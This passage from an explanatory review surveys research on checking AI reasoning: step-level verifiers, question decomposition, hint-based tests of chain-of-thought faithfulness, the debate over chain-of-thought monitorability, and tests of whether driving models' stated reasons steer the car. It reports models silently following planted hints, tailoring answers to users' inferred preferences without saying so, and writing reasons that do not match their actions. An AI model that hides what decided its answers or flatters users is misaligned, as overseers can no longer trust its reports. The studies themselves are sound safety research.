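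A system that acts on its reasoning therefore needs both checks. *PRO-Step* (2026) combines them for models that answer questions from retrieved documents. It trains one judge to assess whether each step is logical and whether the retrieved passages support it. The passages serve as the ground data, so a step that repeats an error in one of them will pass.

Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ProcessLight*, check claims with a program instead. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to control traffic lights in a simulator. Before it chooses which directions get a green light, the model works through a fixed series of steps and states claims in a set format, for example that one queue is longer than another. The program compares these with the traffic data:

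step score = −1 if the data contradict any claim; otherwise (key claims matched) / (all key claims)

A larger model lists each step's key claims in advance. If a step has four and the model states three correctly, it scores 0.75. Adding one false claim lowers the score to −1, and adding irrelevant true ones doesn't raise it. Zhao and colleagues also remove each step in turn and measure how much the probabilities of the possible actions change. Steps that influence the action more then receive more of the credit or blame for the outcome.

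They report average travel times on real traffic patterns from two Chinese cities:

| Training | Jinan | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 321 s | 352 s |
| Imitation, then reward for the outcome | 306 s | 334 s |
| Imitation, then step scores as well | 294 s | 321 s |
| Full method | 289 s | 315 s |

The step scores saved another 12 to 13 seconds beyond the outcome reward, perhaps partly because an outcome reward treats every step in a solution alike. When Zhao and colleagues planted false claims and bad final choices in sample solutions, a reward based only on the outcome pushed 22% of the steps in the wrong direction.

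The program checks the claims against the same queue lengths and vehicle counts that the model reads in its prompt, so it tests only whether the model compares those numbers correctly. If a road sensor miscounted a queue, a claim that matched the wrong count would pass even though it was false. Even independent data about the world is of little use if the comparison is lax, as it was when VAGEN's judge accepted generic sentences.

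### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Breaking a question into sub-questions may also affect whether the model's stated answers determine its final answer. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, using an early Claude model and 1,200 multiple-choice questions. One question was whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. In factored decomposition, the model first writes sub-questions, such as when each band formed. It then answers each one in a separate call that contains only that sub-question. In a last call, the model receives the original question with the list of answers (1996 and 2004) and chooses an option.

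The researchers compared this with an ordinary chain of thought and with a version that wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single context. To test whether the model relied on its reasoning, they inserted a mistake into one step, let the model rewrite what followed, and recorded how often its final answer changed. In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
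|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by an inserted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost after a wrong suggestion | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing sub-questions alone made the final answer depend more on the stated facts and barely lowered accuracy. Only answering them in separate contexts protected against the user's suggestion, and this lowered accuracy by about four points. Accuracy was still slightly higher than without any reasoning (79.7%). The protection is incomplete because the suggestion can still influence how the model combines the answers. The three methods did not clearly differ when the bias came from a set of examples in which the right option was always "A". The evidence comes from one model, which is now several generations old.

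None of these tests measures whether the sub-answers are true. But a sub-answer such as the year a band formed is a short, specific claim that anyone can look up, so the format that made the reasoning more faithful also made it easier to check.

At the junction, one model call could receive only a cropped image of the signal and report its colour. It could not infer "red" from the waiting cyclist, because he would not be in the image.

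### Twelve answers, each right 97% of the time

An obvious objection is that errors compound. If each of the twelve answers in the tree is independently right 97% of the time, all twelve are right with probability

0.97¹² ≈ 0.69

To get all twelve right 97% of the time, the system would need about 99.75% accuracy on each. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) likewise scores whole solutions by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct.

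The 69% depends on the errors being independent. If low sun causes several misreadings at once, the errors are concentrated in fewer scenes, and more scenes have none. At 97% accuracy per answer, the chance that all twelve answers are right ranges from 64%, if no two errors ever occur in the same scene, to 97%, if the errors always occur together.

Many errors also leave the decision unchanged. If the stop line is 17 m away instead of 18 m, the car should still stop after 13 m. Errors also spread less in a tree than in a chain. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking advanced maths, marks a step as incorrect if it builds on an earlier mistake, which is reasonable for a proof. But the software's answer about whether the cyclist is standing still does not depend on its estimate of where the stop line is.

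Checking the answers helps most. If a map and a signal that broadcasts its colour settle the first three questions before the car acts, nine uncertain answers remain, and the chance that every answer is right rises to 76%. In a review after the drive, ground data can correct nine answers. The remaining three, which are judgements, are then all correct 91% of the time, if they are as reliable as the other answers.

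A system can also decline to answer when its steps score badly. Uesato and colleagues cut final-answer errors from 14.1% to 2.7% by letting the model skip the 30% of problems where its chosen solution scored lowest. A system driving a moving car can't skip a decision this way, but it can slow the car down.

### Questions that resist splitting

Some questions can't be answered without their context. Predicting whether the cyclist will stay where he is may require knowing whether he is looking over his shoulder and whether the light is about to change. A model call that receives only his position lacks both facts. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw a similar failure, in which the model wrote sub-questions that were unanswerable without more context and sometimes repeated them.

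Ought's early experiments with people don't settle how common such problems are. *Solving math problems by relay* describes one attempt to have groups solve problems through many small contributions. The groups struggled, and it was unclear whether the choice of problems was to blame. Ought described its 2018 experiments as exploratory, meant to improve its methods rather than provide substantial evidence for or against factored cognition.

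One reply is to give each sub-question as much context as it needs, though this can bring back the hints that separate contexts keep out. Another is to accept a partial split. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) instructs a model to divide a proof until each piece is a single minimal deduction, then mark each piece as verified, open or flawed. The model must identify a specific error to mark a piece as flawed, and it leaves a piece open if it can neither confirm nor refute it. In the junction's tree, "Is 2 m enough room?" could also stay open, so a reviewer would know to check it.

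### True parts and a misleading whole

Suppose the software proposes to pull out and pass the cyclist. It states that he is standing still, that the opposite lane is empty for 60 m and that the gap beside him is wide enough. All three claims are true, so three reviewers who each check one will approve them. None of them will notice that the argument leaves out the red light, because each sees only the narrow context that makes a single claim easy to check.

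Scoring coverage partly addresses the problem of omitted claims. Under Zhao and colleagues' rule, a step that omits a key claim loses part of its score even if everything in it is true. But the larger model that compiled the list of key claims can miss the same claim, and then the step loses no points for omitting it. The last question in the tree, whether anything important is missing, has to go to someone who can see the whole junction.

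## Do language models' written reasons show what decided their answers?

A model's reasoning can contain only true claims and still leave out the fact that decided its answer. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* reports a 2026 experiment in which an automated research system at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, looked for such omissions in thirty language models. The system gave them multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one option. Every model sometimes switched to a wrong option because of the hint. The GPT-5.6 models did so especially often and rarely mentioned the hint in the reasoning they displayed. The experiment also found that recent Claude models still use hints, although Anthropic had written in several system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) that they hardly did and that such tests therefore no longer worked.

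### Planting a cue

Suppose a model answers C to a question with four options. A researcher asks again and adds "A Stanford professor indicates the answer is (A)". The model now answers A. The researcher changed nothing else, so the professor's opinion probably caused the switch, but the model's chain of thought discusses the subject at length without mentioning the professor. The model would have passed this cue test if it had written that it was deferring to the professor. Models also change their answers between runs for no visible reason, so researchers subtract an estimate of how often that happens.

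The Redwood experiment used six kinds of hint, such as the user's opinion or grading code that seemed to reveal the answer. The grading code influenced Claude Sonnet 4.5 far more than any other wrong hint, while the user's opinion had almost no effect. Models disclosed wrong hints more often than right ones, by a median of 34 percentage points. Excluding questions that the model could answer correctly on a second try without a hint reduced the gap to 19 points. A reviewer who investigated only wrong answers would therefore overestimate how often the written reasoning discloses hints.

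The absolute rates are less reliable, partly because they depend on which language model judged whether each text mentioned the hint and relied on it. As a judge, Claude 3 Opus accepted far fewer texts than Claude Opus 4.8 did. Users can also see only a summary of the reasoning from the newest Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models, so a hint missing from the summary may have been in the full text.

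Agents can also pick up cues from their tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models material that revealed a user's preference, such as a political leaning before a question about resettling refugees. The material appeared in either the user's message or a tool result, and it either stated the preference or left the model to infer it, for example from emails. When an answer matched the preference, the researchers checked whether the reasoning stated a decision to tailor it. All 15 models stated this less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points, and less often when they had to infer the preference than when it was stated.

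Between 43% and 58% of the answers matched the preference, depending on the condition. Each preference had only two sides, so some answers may have matched by chance, leaving the models with no decision to disclose. This could make the models look less open than they are.

A reader who sees only a model's final answer may miss relevant information in its thinking. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers in which open-weight models had chosen the option favoured by a misleading hint. In 55% of these cases, the hint appeared in the model's thinking but not in its final answer. The share ranged from 20% to 95% across models.

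Cue tests on chains of thought go back to a 2023 experiment by Miles Turpin and colleagues, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Turpin's team reordered the options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position even when it was wrong. This lowered their accuracy by as much as 36%, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern.

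In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write at length before answering. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the hints they used about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The Redwood experiment did not reproduce the DeepSeek figures. There, DeepSeek-R1 followed wrong hints far less often than Chen's team had reported, and the newer judge rated its reasoning as much more faithful.

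### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also change the reasoning and keep the question the same, as Radhakrishnan and colleagues did in their test of sub-questions. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about an imaginary people, 30% of whom own a television. Of those owners, 24% have at least four. The model correctly calculated that 24% of 30% is 7.2%, which was one of the answer options. The researchers then changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning and let it continue. The model calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The answer changed, so it depended on the written reasoning. If the model had still chosen 7.2%, the reasoning would have seemed not to matter.

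A simpler version of this test cuts the reasoning off after each sentence and makes the model answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three open-weight models on maths, logic and science problems. The answer often settled at a single sentence, well before the reasoning ended. One Gemma model typically reached this point after 13% to 23% of its text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that, the models often expressed doubts and rechecked their work, but this had little effect on the answer.

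Scalena and colleagues also altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's solutions to competition problems. Altering 20% of the numbers up to the decisive sentence changed 39% of the answers, while altering 20% of the numbers after it changed 5%. They conclude that the later text has little or no influence. But altering half of the later numbers changed 28% of the answers, so the later text can matter when enough of it is altered. They had also excluded problems on which writing did little to raise the model's confidence, so these results don't cover easy questions.

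Lanham and colleagues' older results suggest that reasoning matters less on easy questions. In a 175-billion-parameter model, reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. On seven of eight tasks, reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the larger model's. The larger model could probably answer more of the questions without writing anything first.

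One of the 2023 findings no longer holds for some newer models. Lanham and colleagues replaced the reasoning with rows of dots and found no improvement in accuracy over answering immediately. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), meaningless filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46% to 57% on arithmetic problems and from 72% to 82% on four-digit multiplication, but it hardly helped GPT-5.2. Some current models can therefore do useful computation while producing text from which a reader can learn nothing about it.

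Either result of an edit is ambiguous. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and worked the answer out again from the question. If the answer changes, the model may have relied on the altered fact, or the edited text may have been so unlike its own writing that it behaved erratically. Researchers can partly control for this last possibility by also rewording the text without changing its meaning. Lanham and colleagues found that such rewording made almost no difference to accuracy. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) uses the same control for driving models.

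### The case against calling it an explanation

Barez and colleagues argue that a chain of thought does not explain an answer unless someone has verified that it is faithful. They set four conditions. Changing a step should be able to change the conclusion. The conclusion must depend only on the stated reasoning. The text must include every critical cause, though not every internal computation. The reasoning must also be sound, which is hard to reconcile with Jacovi and Goldberg's point that a faithful account of a mistake contains the mistake. Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is not strictly required, but they also describe the four conditions as jointly necessary.

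Their best evidence comes from research that looks inside models. Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, and the model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced its internal computation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, choosing an intermediate value of 0.8 because that value would lead to 4. This is stronger evidence than a model's failure to mention a hint, because the researchers could compare the written steps with the computation that produced them.

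Another of their examples is weaker evidence about chains of thought. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using memorised patterns for numbers of about that size, but when asked how it had added them, it described the school method of carrying the one. It gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation could not have guided the calculation.

Barez and colleagues expect such mismatches to persist because language models process information along many paths at once, but a written argument can follow only one. They also worry that people rely on the text as an account of the model's computation, and they classify 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought as doing so. Among papers on autonomous systems, the share was 14 of 37. A language model did most of the classifying, and the figures depend on the method. The first version of the paper, *CoT Is Not Explainability*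 (2025), put the share for autonomous systems at 17 of 27.

### The case for reading it anyway

Barez and colleagues still recommend using chains of thought to monitor models, and the defenders of written reasoning mostly claim that it is useful evidence, even if incomplete. The two sides therefore disagree less than the paper's title suggests.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from AI companies, universities and other institutes, distinguishes two reasons why a model might reveal its thinking. The model may tend to write its thoughts down even when it doesn't need to, or it may be unable to do the task without writing. The second reason arises because most language models pass information through a fixed number of layers for each piece of text they write. A long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through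 the text, which serves as working memory. On a hard enough task, the text must contain some of the information the model uses, though not necessarily all of it or in a form people can understand.

Cue tests give this argument some support. *LLM CoTs remain monitorable*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, compares simple hints with complex ones that take reasoning to decode. With simple hints, GPT-5.5 chose the hinted option without disclosing the hint 38 percentage points more often than it chose that option when given no hint. For gpt-oss-120b, the difference was only 3 points. With complex hints, the models chose the hinted option about as often as they did without a hint. So the models largely used hints silently only when the hints needed no written work. The results with filler text suggest that models may also come to use complex hints silently as they learn to do more without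 writing.

Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how much a model's reasoning reveals, publish the results, and consider them when choosing training methods and architectures. An architecture in which the model reasons in numbers instead of words could remove the readable text altogether. Rewarding or penalising the text itself during training can also change what it reveals.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes the chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It argues that developers can learn from how a model uses this scratchpad even if it does not record every influence on the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests why a model's chain of thought might leave out a hint. Its sentences usually help the model reach an answer, and mentioning the hint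 may not help.

### Is silence evidence of unfaithfulness?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the cue test itself. They argue that any explanation in words leaves things out, so a text that omits the hint is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. They repeated the test on three small models, and at least 80% of the texts failed. Then they had the models write many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For the professor's opinion, this chance was close to 90% in one model and below 50% in the other two. For hints in metadata or in marks beside the options, extra attempts hardly raised the chance.

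The 90% is less reassuring than it sounds. A model that mentions the professor in only 13% of its texts will mention him at least once in 16 attempts with a probability of

1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89

A user normally reads one text, and in this example that text would omit the professor 87% of the time.

Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is stronger. They measured how much of a hint's influence passes through the reasoning, using the probability P that the model gives to the hinted option:

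direct effect = P(with hint, old reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

indirect effect = P(no hint, new reasoning) − P(no hint, old reasoning)

The old reasoning is what the model wrote without the hint, and the new reasoning is what it wrote when it had the hint but didn't mention it. Suppose P is 10% with the old reasoning and no hint. Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises P to 30%, a direct effect of 20 points. Using the new reasoning without the hint raises P from 10% to 60%, an indirect effect of 50 points. Here, the hint works mostly by changing what the model writes.

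With the professor's opinion, the average indirect effect was above zero for all three small models on every task, so the written reasoning did affect the answers. But a text can have this effect just by ending with "so the answer is A", which passes on the professor's influence without mentioning him. That omission is a failure for a reader who needs to know what decided the answer, even if every sentence in the text played a part.

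### When the claims can be checked

Most chains of thought are hard to check against data, but chemistry is an exception. If a model writes that a molecule contains a carboxylic acid, software can check the claim against the molecule's structure. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) did this for several models in *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad*. One model, Chem-R, had to identify molecules from 3,300 written descriptions. It got 41% exactly right, but 31% of those right answers came with at least one claim about a chemical group that appeared in neither the question nor the molecule. Wrong answers came with such claims about equally often, so a reader could not have judged the claims by whether the answer was right.

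The true claims had little influence on the answers. Li and colleagues took 669 right answers from Chem-R and replaced true claims about chemical groups in the reasoning with false ones. Only 5% of the answers became wrong, compared with 41% when they made the same kind of change in the question. Replacing the whole reasoning with that for another molecule had more effect, changing about 30% of the right answers. Part of the reasoning's influence came from rough drafts of the structure, written in a notation that chemists use for molecules. Among answers with such drafts, corrupting the draft made 11% wrong, while corrupting the claims about groups made 6% wrong.

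Li and colleagues then trained Chem-R further, rewarding a right answer only if its reasoning contained no invented groups. The share of invented claims fell from 23% to 4%, with no loss of accuracy. But the model's answers did not depend more on its claims after this training. When the researchers corrupted the retrained model's claims in the same way, only 2% of its answers with drafts became wrong.

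Checking the claims against ground data would have caught the invented groups but passed the true claims that hardly affected the answer. Checking whether the steps were consistent with one another would also have missed those claims because, as Foutter and colleagues point out, a system can keep its stated steps consistent even when it bypasses them.

The argument that hard tasks force models to write down their reasoning gives little reason to think that models use simple written claims such as "the light is red". A model can recognise a red light without a long series of steps, so it could always write the claim and still not use it to decide its answer.

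A decisive fact missing from a model's stated reasons is harder to find than a stated claim that didn't affect the answer, because there is no text to check or edit. Suppose the software at the junction stops for the cyclist but reports only the red light. Requiring it to report cyclists too would add another true claim without showing which fact made the car stop. A reviewer could remove the cyclist from the input and see whether the car still stops, but she would first have to suspect that he mattered. Cue tests on language models have the same limit, since they can reveal only the influences that a researcher thought to plant.

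## In driving models, does the stated reasoning steer the car?

A reviewer who suspects that the car stopped for a cyclist can erase the cyclist from the camera images and run the software again. Driving suits this kind of test well because she can check a stated reason against labelled scene data and measure, in metres, how far the output path moves when she changes the reason. A multiple-choice answer either changes or stays the same, which can hide small effects.

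In October 2026, Manalu and colleagues tested four driving VLAs by changing the models' written reasoning in one experiment and the camera images in another. They report how far the path moved, which measures each change's influence but not whether the new path was better or worse.

### How the text can reach the path

All four models write their reasoning before they compute a path, but they differ in how the text can affect the path. *AutoVLA* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a single network that writes the reasoning and computes the path. It builds the path by choosing short movements from a fixed list, one at a time, much as a language model chooses words. Each choice can draw on the reasoning, the images and the earlier choices.

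In *ORION* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model answers questions about the scene and then produces a planning token, a list of numbers meant to summarize the scene and the answers. A separate planner turns these numbers into a path. The planner never receives the words, so editing them can change the path only by changing the numbers.

The other two models come from the chip company NVIDIA. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a language model that writes a short "chain of causation" giving a driving decision and its causes. A second network, the action expert, reads the language model's internal values for the images, the car's recent motion and the text. It starts from random noise and, in ten steps, works out the car's acceleration and steering for the next 6.4 seconds. Alpamayo-1.5 has the same design. According to Manalu and colleagues, the version of Alpamayo-R1 they tested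 learned only by imitation, while Alpamayo-1.5 also went through reinforcement learning.

In all of these designs, the images and the car's motion can affect the path without passing through the text, so the text isn't a bottleneck. Manalu and colleagues left out another model, OmniDrive, because its path planner doesn't receive the reasoning at all.

### Five edits and a paraphrase

Manalu and colleagues first let each model write its reasoning and compute a path. They then replaced the text and had the model compute the path again from the same images, motion history and random seed. Suppose the original text was "Stop for the cyclist waiting ahead". The five edits would work like this:

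| Edit | Replacement text |
|---|---|
| Delete | Nothing |
| Filler | Full stops and line breaks of the same length |
| Mistake | A language model's rewrite with a different decision, such as "Pull away, since the cyclist has left the lane" |
| Negate | A fixed template that reverses the decision, such as "Nothing blocks the road, so the car should keep its speed" |
| Swap | A decision from another scene, such as "Move left to pass the parked lorry" |

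Deletion and filler test whether the model needs meaningful text at all. The other three edits test whether it responds to what the text means. To allow for the effect of new wording alone, the researchers also tried a paraphrase, such as "Come to a halt behind the cyclist in front", and subtracted its effect:

effect of an edit = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

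D is the average distance between matching points on the two paths. If the "mistake" text moves the path by 0.9 m and the paraphrase moves it by 0.3 m, the effect is 0.6 m.

To judge whether such an effect is large, the researchers also blanked each model's camera images and measured how far the path moved. They used 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV. The table gives each text effect as a percentage of the camera effect, shown in the last column.

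| Model and dataset | Delete | Filler | Mistake | Negate | Swap | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19% | 17% | 8% | 1% | 1% | 2.37 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26% | 17% | 10% | 1% | 4% | 2.58 m |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7% | 8% | −1% | 4% | 1% | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7% | 1% | 15% | 3% | 2% | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0% | 3% | 19% | 18% | 14% | 3.28 m |

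AutoVLA and ORION reacted more to missing or meaningless text than to text with a different meaning, perhaps only because an empty reasoning field is unlike anything in their training data. ORION's negative figure means the "mistake" text changed its path slightly less than the paraphrase did.

Alpamayo-1.5 was the only model that clearly responded to all three changes of meaning. Deleting its text had no more effect than rewording it, perhaps because the model can usually reach the same decision from the images alone. If so, its text would make little difference unless it was false.

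### How large is 19%?

The largest shift from changing the text's meaning averaged 0.64 m along the path, about 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. That doesn't mean the text determines 19% of the path, because blanking the cameras removes everything the model can see, while these edits change one decision and leave the road in view. A car that keeps stopping for a visible cyclist after someone changes its text to "pull away" is behaving safely, but its text isn't a reliable account of why it stopped.

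The effect averaged 2.1 m by the end of the path, which at the junction is the whole gap between the car and the cyclist. But this is small compared with the change some edits would produce if the car followed them fully. At 30 km/h, a car that keeps its speed covers 53 m in 6.4 seconds, while the car in the example stops after 13 m, a difference of 40 m. Fully following an edit that calls for a small sideways movement might shift the path by only half a metre. Because the cases differ so much, the average can't show whether a few paths followed the new text completely or many shifted slightly.

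### Erasing the object that the model named

In the second experiment, Manalu and colleagues looked for scenes where a model's reasoning named a single object, such as a stopped truck, as the cause of its action. They used an image-editing model to erase the object, along with its shadow and reflections, from every relevant camera frame. The driving model then wrote new reasoning and computed a new path. Human raters gave the editing method 4.61 out of 5 for realism and accuracy. The researchers produced edited images for 157 objects named by Alpamayo-1.5, 164 named by Alpamayo-R1 and 104 named by AutoVLA.

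In every case Manalu and colleagues evaluated, the new reasoning stopped citing the erased object, so the models' references to objects depended on the images. But the new path didn't always match the new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5 first wrote that it would move right because of a stopped truck. After the truck was erased, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, yet its path stayed about the same. They give examples of this mismatch but don't report how often it occurred.

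Researchers showed in November 2026 that the opposite mismatch can also occur, where a change to the image alters the action but not the written rationale.

### Left, right and the half-metre nudge

Manalu and colleagues also compared the models' unedited text with their paths. In scenes where the text stated a move to the left or right, they checked whether the path ended on that side. AutoVLA's path did so in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%). Alpamayo-1.5's path did so in 71 of 155 scenes (46%) and Alpamayo-R1's in 59 of 121 (49%), about the rate expected from a coin toss.

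The measurement may account for part of the apparent systematic contradiction in the Alpamayo figures. Many of the decisions these models learned to state are small. *Alpamayo-R1* defines an in-lane nudge as a temporary offset that gives an obstacle more room without crossing a lane line. A car that nudges right around a truck and then returns to the middle of its lane has followed the stated decision, but the end of its path shows little sign of the move.

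A curve in the road can also hide a nudge to one side. Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h moves half a metre to the right while the road curves left with a radius of 500 m. After 6.4 seconds, the curve alone has taken the car about 2.8 m to the left of its original heading. If the check uses that heading as its reference, it will record a contradiction even if the car is still half a metre right of the lane's centre.

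The distances between endpoints fit this explanation. For Alpamayo-1.5, the median endpoints of the "left" and "right" paths were only 0.01 m apart, compared with 7.06 m for AutoVLA on DriveLM. A gap of 7 m suggests turns or lane changes, which are much easier to detect. However, a model that announced nudges and never made them would also produce a gap near zero. Measuring the car's largest offset from the lane's centre as it passes the obstacle would distinguish the two cases. Until that is done, 71 of 155 is weak evidence that Alpamayo-1.5's stated directions are false.

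The high agreement between AutoVLA's text and its path is also weak evidence that the text steers the car. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction, such as to turn left, which could determine both. When the researchers replaced its stated decision with one from another scene, the path hardly changed. The stated direction is therefore usually right but may have little influence on the path.

### Training without reasoning

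A year earlier, in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) had studied the question by training versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with different information removed. They used about 50,000 examples from recorded human driving. The motion text in the table includes the car's current state, such as its speed, along with its recent positions and navigation goal. The scores, out of 100, come from three-second drives in a simulator.

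| Information used | Driving score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Images, motion text and written reasoning | 92.4 | 2.15% |
| Images and motion text | 92.6 | 2.55% |
| Motion text only | 92.5 | 2.45% |
| Images and reasoning, motion text without recent positions | 87.9 | 5.09% |
| Images and reasoning only | 79.2 | 6.58% |

A model that never saw the road scored as well as one that saw it and reasoned about it. From these results, Song and colleagues proposed that the reasoning is a by-product of training and that the path comes mainly from the car's stated motion and goal. They call this the reasoning-planning decoupling hypothesis.

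The equal scores show that the model didn't need reasoning to do well on this test. A model trained with reasoning may still use it, though, since one trained without it may reach the same score in another way. Where a car will be in three seconds also depends mostly on its current speed, so even perfect reasoning could improve the score only in the few scenes where something changes.

Song and colleagues also edited a finished model's text, although Manalu and colleagues describe this work as resting on training comparisons alone. Replacing the model's stated decision with an incompatible one from another scene hardly changed the driving score (92.2 against 92.4). Replacing the images with a contradictory scene had no larger effect. The score is a less sensitive measure than how far the path moves, because a path can shift by a metre and still score just as well.

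Their tests of motion history are more revealing. In one, they added a false sideways component to the car's stated velocity, equal to 10% of its speed. The end of the planned path moved 5.9 m on average, about twice as far as if the model had followed the false velocity. In another, they mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent positions, so a drift to the left became a drift to the right, and the planned manoeuvre reversed too. In every output they inspected from one model, the stated reasoning correctly supported one direction, but the path went in the other.

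Reinforcement learning didn't restore the link between reasoning and path, and Song and colleagues conclude that the problem is fundamental. But they rewarded only accurate paths and correctly formatted output, so a model could earn full reward with reasoning that was false or had no effect on its path. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of rewarding reasoning that is true or that influences the path.

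### One scene, five rationales

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can identify which objects in a scene matter. At a junction, a green light may be the reason the car proceeds, while a pedestrian beside the crosswalk would matter only if she stepped out. A car parked at the roadside may not matter at all. The researchers put 7,285 questions about these differences to ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best model got 70.6% right, compared with 45.8% expected from guessing.

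Across 13 models, those that answered more questions correctly didn't predict paths more accurately (the correlation was about −0.1). With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere between −0.6 and 0.5. Even a strong correlation across models wouldn't show whether any one of them uses the knowledge reflected in its answers to predict paths.

The researchers also asked for a new path after describing a change to the scene in words, for example by asking what the car would do if the light were red. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of these cases. But the cameras still showed the original scene, so a model could also fail by giving more weight to the images than to the question.

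In a more direct test, Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasoning itself, though only in one scene, where a car accelerates through a green light. They inserted five rationales, one each for caution, emergency braking, acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. OpenREAD, one of the driving models, produced nearly the same path for all five when it had the images. The paths differed when the researchers hid the images, and differed more when they also hid the motion history. This model seems to use the text as a fallback when better information is missing.

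In Chembu and colleagues' test, Alpamayo-1.5's path never changed, even when the inserted text was its only remaining description of the scene. This conflicts with Manalu and colleagues' finding that the same model responds to changes of meaning. Manalu and colleagues' result deserves more weight because they used 349 events and gave the model its usual kind of input, while Chembu and colleagues used one scene from a different dataset. The complete lack of response in Chembu and colleagues' test also raises the possibility that the inserted text never reached the action expert.

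### Hazards perceived without braking

The weak link between reasoning and action matters most when a car has to brake. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated scenes that were identical except that one had a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. Alpamayo-1.5 planned a path through the obstacle in 58.1% of its attempts. Yet a simple probe could detect the obstacle almost perfectly from the model's internal visual values, and the model often mentioned it in its reasoning. With the obstacle 8 m away, most planned paths included braking, but too late. The researchers call this a perception-action binding gap, meaning that the model has information about the hazard inside it, but that information has too little influence on its action.

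To find out what the planned speed did depend on, they removed one input at a time in 120 real driving clips. Removing the car's motion history changed the planned movement along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking the cameras did, and swapping the reasoning had the smallest effect. The cameras mattered much more for sideways movement. Manalu and colleagues' camera scale combines both kinds of movement, so a text effect of 19% on that scale could be tiny compared with the effect of the car's motion history.

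In another test, Cercola and colleagues turned a stopped vehicle sideways, 8 m ahead of the car. The share of written rationales that called for a stop rose from 10.4% to 99.0%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 m. Turning the vehicle changed the image as well as the text, so the test doesn't isolate the text's influence. Also, if most planned paths already included hard braking at that distance, the new rationale could have shortened them only slightly.

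One of their results on real recordings is weaker than it looks. Across 273 moments with a stationary object ahead, the planned distance rose with the car's speed (a correlation of 0.65) but had no relation to how far away the object was (0.01). Most of these objects were vehicles parked at the kerb, and none required braking, so a careful human driver might well show the same pattern.

The stronger evidence comes from recorded drives that the researchers rebuilt in a simulator, where the model could keep replanning as it approached the vehicle ahead. In 24 scenes, the model had to brake to avoid that vehicle when it stopped. The model slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the vehicle in 13 of those scenes. When the same vehicle drove on, there were no collisions. All the hazards were simulated or reconstructed, because real recordings rarely show a moving car that must brake for a stationary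 obstacle.

The action expert could brake. When Cercola and colleagues used the obstacle's exact position to steer its calculations, the share of paths that went through the obstacle fell from 58.1% to 14.5% in the first set of scenes. All the remaining failures involved obstacles only 8 m away. Other designs may also fail to act on obstacles they describe. Senna, which makes its driving decisions in words, decided to slow down or stop 12% of the time whether or not there was a stopped vehicle in front of it, even though it often described the vehicle.

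### Why the text has so little influence

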